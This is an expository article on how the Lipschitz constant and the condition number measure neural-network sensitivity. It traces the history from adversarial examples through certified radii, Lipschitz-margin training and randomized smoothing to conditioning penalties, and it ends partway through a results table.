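# Condition number and Lipschitz sensitivity of neural networks

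## What the condition number and the Lipschitz constant measure

The Lipschitz constant and the condition number both measure how strongly a function's output responds to a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. The condition number compares relative changes, so it bounds the percentage by which the output can change when the input changes by one percent. Rudolf Lipschitz stated the condition named after him in an 1864 study of Fourier series (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Numerical analysts developed the condition number in the 1940s to predict how rounding errors grow in long calculations. Researchers have applied both to neural networks since the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered by a small amount to make the network give a wrong answer.

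A feedforward neural network turns one list of numbers into another by alternating two operations. A linear layer multiplies the list by a matrix W of learned weights and adds a fixed list b, the bias. An activation function then acts on each entry separately. The best-known activation, ReLU, keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing ρ for the activation, a network with three linear layers is

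f(x) = W₃ ρ(W₂ ρ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

In an image classifier, x holds the pixel values and f(x) holds one score per class. The prediction is the class with the highest score, and the margin is the difference between the two highest scores.

Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a change to x. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The two can differ greatly for the same change. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and if every entry changes by 0.01, the change has L-infinity norm 0.01 but L2 norm 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. Below, ‖x‖ means the L2 norm unless stated otherwise.

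### Singular values and the Lipschitz constant

A matrix W maps the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length one, to an ellipsoid, which may be flattened. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values of W. Each singular value is the factor by which W stretches one of a set of mutually perpendicular input directions. The largest, σ₁, is called the spectral norm and is the most that W can stretch any vector. The smallest is written σₙ.

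A function f is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y,

and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. For a linear layer the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The bias drops out, since it appears in both outputs and cancels in the difference. ReLU has constant 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero can only bring two numbers closer together. Other activations have constants of the same order: Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, correcting some values in the earlier literature.

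For a smooth function the constant has a second description through the Jacobian, the matrix J(x) whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Near x the function behaves like multiplication by J(x), so the spectral norm of J(x) is the steepest local rate of change, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest value this norm takes over all inputs. A ReLU network makes the connection concrete. Around almost every input, each ReLU either passes its entry through or blocks it, and the network above has the Jacobian

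J(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each entry that passes and a 0 for each that ReLU blocks. As x moves, entries switch on and off and the Jacobian changes. The network is linear in pieces, and its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its steepest piece.

Since no D can lengthen a vector, the spectral norm of J(x) is at most the product of the spectral norms of W₁, W₂ and W₃. This product bound is easy to compute but can be far too large. For example, if the first layer multiplies two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10, each layer has spectral norm 10 and the product bound is 100. But the second layer cancels the first layer's scaling, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, with or without a ReLU between them. The bound is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most arrives at the next layer aligned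 with the direction that the next layer stretches most.

The steepest piece may also lie far from any input of interest. For example, the function that equals 0 for t ≤ 1 and 100(t − 1) for t > 1 has Lipschitz constant 100 but is constant near t = 0. The local Lipschitz constant is the same maximum taken only over a small ball around one input. For this function, it is 0 on the ball of radius 0.5 around t = 0.

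All of these constants depend on the norm. Consider a single score that adds up the 3,072 entries of the small image, each with weight 0.1. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.1 × √3072, about 5.5, for input changes measured in L2, and 0.1 × 3072, about 307, for changes measured in L-infinity. With either constant, the change of 0.01 in every entry can move the score by about 3.07. A Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret without its norm, and comparing constants in different norms means little.

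### The condition number

The condition number of a matrix is σ₁/σₙ, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It comes out of two inequalities. Let x be an input and δ a change to it. Then

‖W(x + δ) − Wx‖ = ‖Wδ‖ ≤ σ₁ ‖δ‖,

‖Wx‖ ≥ σₙ ‖x‖.

The output change is at most the largest singular value times the input change, and the output itself is at least the smallest singular value times the input. Dividing the first line by the second gives

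‖Wδ‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ (σ₁/σₙ) × ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖.

Equality holds when x points along the least stretched direction and δ along the most stretched one. The bound is therefore a worst case over both inputs and changes, and for most pairs of x and δ the relative change is smaller. The bound also doesn't account for a bias, which cancels in the numerator on the left side but not in the denominator, so a layer with a perfectly conditioned matrix can still amplify relative changes. If W is the identity and b = (−1, 0), the input (1, 0.01) gives the output (0, 0.01). Changing the input by one percent, to (1, 0.02), doubles the output.

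Both halves of the inequality appear in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (von Neumann and Goldstine, 1947), which defines the upper and lower bounds of a matrix as the greatest and least length it gives to a vector of length one. Von Neumann and Goldstine wanted to know how many digits a computer must carry to invert a large matrix. For a symmetric n by n matrix with positive eigenvalues, they showed that the computed inverse multiplied by the original differs from the identity by at most 14.24 × (σ₁/σₙ) × n² units in the last digit carried. They also used statistical results of Valentine Bargmann, by which σ₁/σₙ is of order n for a random n by n matrix. By that estimate, a square weight matrix with 1,000 rows of random entries has a condition number on the order of 1,000 before any training.

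The name came a year later. Turing (1948), in *Rounding-Off Errors in Matrix Processes*, remarked that people sometimes used "ill-conditioned" merely as a term of abuse and set out to give it a meaning. His example was the pair of equations

1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7 and −0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2.

Add one hundredth of the first equation to the second, and use the result in place of the first:

−0.786x + 1.709y = −1.173 and −0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2.

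The solution is the same, but the two equations are now nearly copies of each other, and a small rounding error in any coefficient shifts the answer a long way. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, σ₁/σₙ, rises from about 1.2 to about 228. Turing's two condition numbers instead multiply the size of a matrix by the size of its inverse. One version calculates size from the squares of all the entries, and the other from the largest entry. If size is measured by the spectral norm, the product is exactly σ₁/σₙ, because the most the inverse can stretch a vector is by a factor of 1/σₙ. In *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?*, Higham (2019) knows of no use of the term "condition number" before Turing's, though he traces the ratio to work by Wittmeyer in 1936, for the same symmetric matrices that von Neumann and Goldstine treated.

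John Rice extended the idea to nonlinear functions in 1966. In the form that Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, gives, the relative condition number of f at the point x is

cond(f, x) = ‖x‖ ‖J(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

The middle factor, ‖J(x)‖, is the local rate of change described above, which the University of Utah's *Lecture notes* on numerical analysis define as the absolute condition number. The other two factors express the changes as fractions of the input and output. For the natural logarithm, the formula gives 1/|log x|. At x = 1.001 this is about 1,000, even though the slope is close to 1, because the logarithm is almost zero there and raising x by 0.1% roughly doubles it. At x = 22,026, where the logarithm is 10, the condition number is 0.1. Unlike a matrix, a nonlinear function can have a condition number below 1.

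### Why neither number determines the other

Multiplying a matrix by 10 multiplies every singular value by 10, so the Lipschitz constant grows tenfold while the ratio σ₁/σₙ does not change. Turing pointed out that his condition numbers are also unchanged by this rescaling. Four two-by-two matrices show how much the two measures can differ.

| Matrix | Singular values | Lipschitz constant | Condition number |
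|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the identity | 10 and 10 | 10 | 1 |
| diag(1, 0.01) | 1 and 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| diag(1, 0), a projection | 1 and 0 | 1 | infinite |
| [[1, 100], [0, 1]] | about 100.01 and 0.01 | about 100 | about 10,000 |

Ten times the identity matrix makes both the input and any change to it ten times larger, so a one percent change stays a one percent change. The matrix diag(1, 0.01), which keeps the first entry and divides the second by 100, never enlarges a change. Its condition number is 100 because it can shrink an input 100 times more than it shrinks a change to that input. For example, it maps (0, 1) to (0, 0.01). If the input moves to (0.01, 1), a change of one percent, the output moves to (0.01, 0.01). The output also changes by 0.01, which is 100 percent of its original length.

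One of Turing's examples is essentially this matrix. He divided the first row of a rotation matrix by 100, which left singular values of 1 and 0.01. Shrinking that row was all it took to raise the first of his condition numbers from 1 to 50.005.

A projection that sends the second entry to zero is the extreme case, with an infinite condition number under the usual convention. The input (0, 1) gives an output of length zero, so any change to the first entry produces an infinitely large relative change in the output. The Lipschitz constant is still 1, so projecting never moves two points further apart. Projections are common in networks because a layer with more inputs than outputs always sends some directions to zero, and ReLU sends negative entries to zero.

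Some authors keep the condition number finite by leaving zero singular values out of the ratio. *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti et al., 2023) defines the condition number through the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only on the directions it does not erase. Under this definition a projection has condition number 1, but the inequality derived above fails for some inputs. For example, projection onto the first coordinate sends (0.01, 1) to (0.01, 0). Adding 0.01 to the first entry changes the input by one percent and doubles the output, so the relative change is amplified by a factor of 100. Under the ordinary definition the inequality still holds, but it gives no finite bound when σₙ is zero.

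Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, have a condition number and a Lipschitz constant of one. All their singular values are 1, so they preserve lengths and distances, and Turing called them "the best conditioned matrices". Orthogonal layers, which are linear layers with orthogonal matrices, are one way to build a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning a network whose construction guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most one. A 1-Lipschitz layer doesn't need a low condition number, since diag(1, 0.01) and diag(1, 0) also have a Lipschitz constant of one, but their condition numbers are 100 and infinity.

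### Singular values, not eigenvalues

The last matrix in the table shows why eigenvalues should not be confused with singular values, as they often are. An eigenvalue of a matrix W is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = λv, so it gives the stretch only along directions that the matrix leaves in place. Both eigenvalues of [[1, 100], [0, 1]] are 1, but the matrix stretches (0, 1) about a hundredfold, to (100, 1), and shrinks (−100, 1) about a hundredfold, to (0, 1). Its singular values differ by a factor of about 10,000, and a relative change in the input can grow by that whole factor. Moving the input from (−100, 1) to (−100, 2), a change of about one percent, moves the output from (0, 1) to (100, 2), a change of about 10,000 percent.

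For symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues, the singular values equal the eigenvalues, so the ratio of eigenvalues was enough for the analyses of the 1930s and 1940s. Weight matrices are rarely symmetric, and many are not square and so have no eigenvalues. Every matrix has singular values, which can be computed as the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.

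### Absolute change, relative change and the margin

Savostianova and colleagues present the two measures as absolute and relative versions of one idea, and they argue that the relative version may be more informative because models and data can take arbitrarily large or small values. This argument is reasonable when the output itself matters, as in a calculation whose answer should be right to three digits. But a classifier's prediction depends on which score is highest.

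Suppose a change δ moves the scores by a total L2 distance of at most L‖δ‖. The most efficient way to spend that distance is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by equal amounts, which closes the gap between them by √2 × L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

√2 × L × ‖δ‖ < margin.

This inequality gives the certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. Computing the radius requires both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. For example, if a two-class classifier uses its two inputs as its scores, then at x = (1, 0.9) the margin is 0.1 and the nearest input with tied scores is about 0.07 away. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the margin to 1, but it also raises the Lipschitz constant to 10 and leaves the nearest tie in the same place. Brau and colleagues note in their tutorial that a large margin is not evidence of robustness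 unless the Lipschitz constant is also known.

The condition number does not correctly rank these cases by fragility. Changing the weights to diag(1, 0.01) gives a condition number of 100. At the same input (1, 0.9), the scores are then 1 and 0.009, and the nearest tie is about 0.99 away, fourteen times further than with the perfectly conditioned matrix. At the input (0.02, 1), the ill-conditioned classifier is closer to a tie, at a distance of 0.01 compared with about 0.69 for the well-conditioned one. Each result depends on where the input lies relative to the line of tied scores, and the condition number gives no information about that. Whether trained networks with large condition numbers tend to be more fragile is an empirical question.

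Multiplying a relative bound by the length of the output gives an absolute bound. For a linear layer without bias, this is (σ₁/σₙ) × (‖Wx‖/‖x‖) × ‖δ‖. Since ‖Wx‖ is at least σₙ‖x‖, this bound is never tighter than σ₁‖δ‖, which the Lipschitz constant gives directly. A prediction flips when the absolute change in the scores uses up the margin. The Lipschitz constant bounds this change, whereas the condition number bounds it relative to the size of the output.

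## 2013 to 2019: From adversarial examples to a certified radius

Two papers from 2013 showed how to fool a classifier using its gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference that year and posted it online in 2017. They studied security software, which malware writers have a motive to evade. Their classifier computes a score g(x) for a file x and flags the file if g(x) is zero or more. The attacker lowers g(x) by gradient descent, staying within a fixed distance of the original file.

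Biggio and colleagues' main experiment used counts of keywords in PDF files as inputs. The attacker could only add keywords, because deleting objects tends to corrupt a PDF. Against a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the counts, five to ten extra keywords were almost always enough. Neural networks seemed much more robust, partly because the attack's gradient descent stalled. The networks end in a sigmoid, whose slope is g(1 − g), where g is its output. If the number entering the sigmoid is 10, this slope is about 0.00005, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so gradient descent hardly moves. When they added a term that pulled the attack towards known harmless files, it left the flat region and evaded the networks far more often, which showed that a small slope at an input did not mean nearby inputs were safe.

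Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For each image and a chosen wrong class, they searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network choose that class, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard optimisation routine to approximate the solution. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. For AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs, the typical change per pixel was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness levels.

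Random changes of this size have almost no effect. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also carried over between networks, so they were not just accidents of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, made adversarial examples for one and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

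### The product bound and AlexNet

To explain how such small changes could have such large effects, Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer. The product bound, which came earlier from the Jacobian of a ReLU network, holds for layers of any kind. If layer k has Lipschitz constant L_k, it enlarges the distance between two inputs at most L_k times, and each later layer contributes its own factor. After K layers,

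‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_K × … × L₂ × L₁ × ‖x − y‖.

With ReLU as the activation, L_k is at most the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. It is also linear, but its full matrix is enormous. Szegedy and colleagues avoided writing it out by using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution multiplies each frequency component by its own small matrix, so the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among those matrices. For example, a filter that averages two neighbouring pixels has norm 1, reached on a uniform image. A filter that subtracts one neighbour from the other has norm 2, reached on an image whose pixels alternate between 1 and −1.

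The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. The bounds for its three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, were 3.12, 4 and 4. No layer's bound exceeds 11, but the product of all eight, which the paper does not calculate, is about 793,000.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", whereas small bounds rule them out. The second claim holds only if the prediction's margin is large enough compared with the bound. They also suggested penalising the layer bounds during training, an idea that later work took up.

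In the earlier example of two cancelling layers, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), the product bound was 100 although the true constant was 1. With a ReLU between the layers, an input (x₁, x₂) passes through the network as follows:

(x₁, x₂) → (10x₁, 0.1x₂) → (max(0, 10x₁), max(0, 0.1x₂)) → (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)).

The last step works because ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so max(0, 10x₁) is 10 × max(0, x₁), and the factor 0.1 then cancels the 10. The whole network computes the ReLU of its input. Stacking four copies raises the product bound to 100 million but leaves the function unchanged, since applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once.

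On real networks, the bound can be far above any slope found in tests. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a bound of 2,510 for another trained copy of AlexNet, while the largest ratio of output change to input change among the samples was 0.00732. The true constant lies between these numbers. Later methods compute tighter bounds than the product but require more computation.

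### The linear argument

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier speculated that adversarial examples form rare pockets, scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Under that explanation, the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

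Consider a score w·x, the sum of n input entries multiplied by their weights. An attacker may change every entry by at most ε, which is a limit on the L-infinity norm. The best choice is to raise each entry with a positive weight by ε and lower each entry with a negative weight by ε. Every term of the sum then pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

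where m is the average absolute weight. The perturbation budget ε is the same however many entries there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

For example, suppose the average absolute weight m is 0.01 and the attacker may change each of the n entries by one brightness level, ε = 1/255. The attacker can move the score by about 0.03 on an MNIST digit, which has 784 entries, and by about 5.9 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528. Random changes mostly cancel, which is why a classifier can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a tiny deliberate change. If all the weights have the same absolute value and each entry goes up or down by one level at random, the score typically moves by ε × m × √n. For the photograph this is about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than under the attack.

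The argument depends on how the weights scale as images grow. If the average weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the attacker gains nothing from the extra entries. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the effect still grows, but only in proportion to √n.

A deep network is not linear, but it has a gradient at almost every input. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the training loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, as if it were linear around x. The best attack is then a single step:

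δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

They called this the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network with a piecewise linear activation called maxout misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks are close to linear. They also found that moving further along the attack direction kept producing errors over a broad range of distances, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

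A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by counting the pieces on the line from an image to its adversarial version. The paper reports that this line crosses many pieces, and that the gradient sign direction tends to cross more of them than a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does refute the claim that the network is exactly linear between the two images. But the adding-up argument only needs the slope to stay roughly the same along the line, and a line can cross many pieces whose slopes are nearly equal. How well the argument accounts for deep networks therefore depends on how much the slope changes from piece to piece, which a count of pieces does not measure.

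Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack as a defence, by training the network on altered images as well as clean ones. This adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate under the gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. They also tried penalising the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer. For a single linear score, this sum is the Lipschitz constant for L-infinity changes, so the penalty was an early way to limit sensitivity directly. It did badly, leaving the network with more than 5% error on its training set even with a coefficient of 0.0025. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such a penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because no single change lines up with the weights of every unit at once. The product bound is loose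 for much the same reason.

### From slope to guarantee

A network with an error rate of 17.9% under one attack may have a higher one under another. Over the next few years, researchers proposed many defences that withstood known attacks but failed against new ones. This led some researchers to look for guarantees that hold against every possible attack.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave a guarantee based on the local Lipschitz constant. Let c be the predicted class at x, and let

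g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

be its lead over another class j. Choose a radius R, and let K_j be the largest gradient norm of g_j anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. Then the prediction stays the same for every change δ with

‖δ‖ < the smaller of R and min_j g_j(x)/K_j.

The proof follows a straight line from x to x + δ. As long as the line stays in the ball, the lead g_j falls by at most K_j per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before ‖δ‖ reaches g_j(x)/K_j. The guarantee holds for any R, so one can try several values and keep the best result. The theorem also covers other norms. For L-infinity changes, K_j uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

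A Lipschitz constant taken over a ball can guarantee a much larger radius than one taken over the whole input space. Suppose the lead is 0.4, and its slope is at most 0.5 within a distance of 1 from the input but reaches 100 further away. The global constant guarantees a radius of 0.4/100 = 0.004. With R = 1, the local constant guarantees a radius of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is valid because it is less than R.

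Hein and Andriushchenko expected real classifiers to look like this. They thought an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between classes, so those changes alone would determine the global constant. In tests on networks with one hidden layer, their local guarantees were up to eight times larger than global ones. They predicted that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks, but their method was also limited to shallow networks because the computation it requires grows rapidly with depth.

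A year later, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, made the global constant work better than this prediction suggested. Their guarantee is the certified radius described earlier, which needs only the margin at x and an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm:

certified radius = margin / (√2 × L).

To prove it, let c be the predicted class at x and let j be the highest-scoring other class after the change δ. Write a for the amount by which the score of c falls and b for the amount by which the score of j rises. The new lead of c over j is

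f_c(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) − (a + b) ≥ margin − (a + b).

The inequality holds because the margin is the lead over the runner-up at x, and the lead over any other class is at least as large. It remains to limit a + b. These are the changes in two entries of the output, and the whole output moves by at most L‖δ‖, so

a² + b² ≤ L² ‖δ‖².

Since (a − b)² is never negative, 2ab ≤ a² + b², and therefore

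(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2L² ‖δ‖².

Taking square roots gives a + b ≤ √2 × L‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ is below margin/(√2 × L), the lead stays positive, so the prediction cannot change. The sum a + b reaches this limit when a = b, the equal split described earlier.

For example, a margin of 0.5 and L = 1 give a certified radius of 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. The usual test radius for small colour images is 36/255, or about 0.141, so this prediction passes. With L = 1, any margin above 0.2 is enough. If the best known bound for the same network were a loose L = 100, the certified radius would be 0.0035 and the prediction would fail the test, even though the network would be just as robust.

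Using the last layer's individual weight vectors, instead of only its spectral norm, can give a larger certified radius. If w_c and w_j are the weight vectors for classes c and j, and the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant L′, then the score for c minus the score for j has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ × L′. For example, if L′ = 1 and the only two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the last layer's spectral norm is about 1.34, so the general formula divides the margin by √2 × 1.34, or about 1.90. The refined formula divides it by the length of the difference between the two vectors, about 0.63, which makes the certified radius three times as large. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this refinement in their experiments.

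They also extended the product bound to other components of modern networks. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, their Lipschitz constants add. If an input entry belongs to as many as n overlapping pooling windows, the bound grows by a factor of up to √n. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a layer's output, multiplies the bound by its largest scaling factor. Earlier regularisation methods limited the weight matrices but ignored this scaling factor, so the normalisation layers could undo the limits.

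A loose bound is less of a problem if training takes it into account. Lipschitz-margin training sets a target radius r and adds √2 × r × L to the score of every class except the correct one before computing the loss. The loss is then low only if the correct class's original score exceeds all the others by more than √2 × r × L. Training can achieve this by increasing the margins or reducing L.

On a small network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Tsuzuku and colleagues also estimated why the guarantee had been so weak before. In the ordinarily trained network, the computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Replacing that global slope with the steepest one near each image would have improved the guarantee by only a factor of 1.13. The search can miss the steepest slopes, so these figures are estimates. But they suggest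 that most of the weakness, at least in this network, came from the loose product bound, and much less from the sharp transitions that worried Hein and Andriushchenko. After Lipschitz-margin training, the bound was only 1.42 times the steepest slope found. The nearest adversarial examples that an attack found were then typically only 1.72 times as far away as the certified radius.

The gains were smaller on a larger network, a 16-layer residual network that reads house numbers from photographs. There the median certified radius was just above 0.029. The trained network did resist attacks better than one trained with ordinary weight decay, at some cost in clean accuracy:

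| L2 size of the attack | Accuracy with weight decay | Accuracy with Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.31% | 96.38% |
| 0.2 | 72.38% | 86.90% |
| 0.5 | 20.98% | 55.11% |
| 1.0 | 2.02% | 17.69% |

This attack failed on more than half of the images at a distance of 0.5, about 17 times the median certified radius. A stronger attack or a tighter bound might have narrowed this gap.

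### What a certificate leaves open

A certified radius guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A network that gives every image the same scores, with one class highest, has a Lipschitz constant of zero and therefore an infinite certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues pointed out that their training method leads to such constant functions if the target radius is set extremely high. If a network misclassifies a cat as a dog, a certificate for that image guarantees that every image within the certified radius is also classified as a dog. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the required radius.

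The guarantee also applies to only one norm. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, an L2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one entry by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 entries by about 0.65 of a level each. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel can easily exceed this budget, even though the shifted image looks the same to a person. Converting the guarantee to another norm can weaken it. The certified L2 radius of 1.02 that Tsuzuku and colleagues reached on their small network covers L-infinity changes only up to about 0.036. They report that a slower method by Kolter and Wong had certified 0.1 in that norm for more than 94% of examples on the same network.

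A small certified radius may mean that an adversarial example is close, or only that the bound on L is loose, so it is not evidence that the network is fragile.

### Randomized smoothing

By 2019, certificates from global Lipschitz bounds were still weak on large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a method that does not analyze the network's layers. They built on work by two other groups, who had proved weaker guarantees for the same method. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which predicts the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to every entry of the input.

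Let p_A be the probability of the most common class at x and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction stays the same within an L2 distance of

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or a function with jumps.

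Their proof finds the worst classifier that is consistent with p_A and p_B. Salman, Yang and colleagues gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which turns the result into a Lipschitz bound. Averaging over noise removes any jumps in f, so the probability p(x) of a given class varies smoothly with x. With s = 1, they first showed that p has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π), or about 0.80. This gives a weak certificate. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the certified radius can't exceed 1/(2 × 0.80), or about 0.63, even if one class has probability 1.

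The remedy is to put the probability on a different scale by applying Φ⁻¹. Suppose f divides the input space with a flat boundary, and x lies at a distance d on the class A side. The noisy input stays on that side with probability p = Φ(d/s), so Φ⁻¹(p) = d/s, which is the distance to the boundary in units of s. This value changes by exactly 1/s per unit of movement towards the boundary. Salman and colleagues proved that no classifier gives a steeper change, since Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s for any f.

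The proof compares two slopes. With Z for standard normal noise and u for a direction of length one, the slope of p in the direction u is

(1/s) × the average of (Z·u), counting only noise for which f returns class A.

For a fixed p, this average is largest when f returns class A exactly where Z·u is largest, which again means a flat boundary. Its maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two by the chain rule cancels the φ terms and leaves 1/s.

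The radius now follows as it did for an ordinary Lipschitz network. A change δ lowers the rescaled score of class A by at most ‖δ‖/s and raises that of the runner-up by at most ‖δ‖/s. The prediction cannot change until the two movements together close the gap, which requires

2‖δ‖/s ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B).

The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each class score separately, so it allows both scores to change by the maximum amount at once. With s = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64, while the bound without rescaling gives 0.25. With the same s, p_A = 0.999 and p_B = 0.001, the radii are 1.55 and 0.31.

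The method scaled to ImageNet, where no other certified defence had been feasible. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3, which needed much stronger noise, they certified 12%, and clean accuracy was 44%. Salman and colleagues raised the certified share at radius 0.5 to 56% by training the base network on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier.

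These percentages depend on sampling, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common class, then 100,000 more to estimate its probability. They replaced p_A with a lower confidence limit and p_B with one minus that limit. For each image, the procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. A certificate from a proven bound on L has no such chance of failure in exact arithmetic.

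Sampling also limits how large a radius the method can certify. Suppose f returns the same class for every input, so that the true radius is infinite. All 100,000 samples then agree, but the lower confidence limit on p_A is only about 0.99993, and the certified radius is about 3.8 × s. Drawing more samples increases this maximum very slowly, and certifying a single ImageNet image already took 110 seconds.

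## 2018 to 2025: Whether ill-conditioned weights make networks fragile

The certificates developed up to 2019 relied on Lipschitz bounds, but some researchers suspected that fragility came from a large condition number instead. In *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018) proposed that ill-conditioned weight matrices are one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Their argument started from the fact that a linear layer amplifies a relative change in its input by at most its condition number. Since an adversarial example differs from the original by a small percentage, they argued that well-conditioned layers should keep the relative change in the output small.

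To lower the condition numbers, they normalised each weight matrix W, measured how far WᵀW was from the identity matrix, and added a multiple of this distance to the training loss as a penalty. The distance is zero if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length one. They set the strength of the penalty for each layer using the layer's condition number and the network's accuracy on clean validation images. They did not use accuracy under attack, so the tuning did not favour the hypothesis.

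The tests used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The table shows the MNIST results for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, ε is the maximum change to each pixel, and the condition number is that of the worst-conditioned layer.

| Training | Largest condition number | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
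|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.56 | 79.12% | 19.03% | 2.38% |
| With the penalty | 3.73 | 87.59% | 38.47% | 2.76% |
| Adversarial | 121.78 | 95.27% | 92.12% | 87.29% |
| Adversarial, with the penalty | 23.49 | 96.56% | 97.41% | 97.90% |

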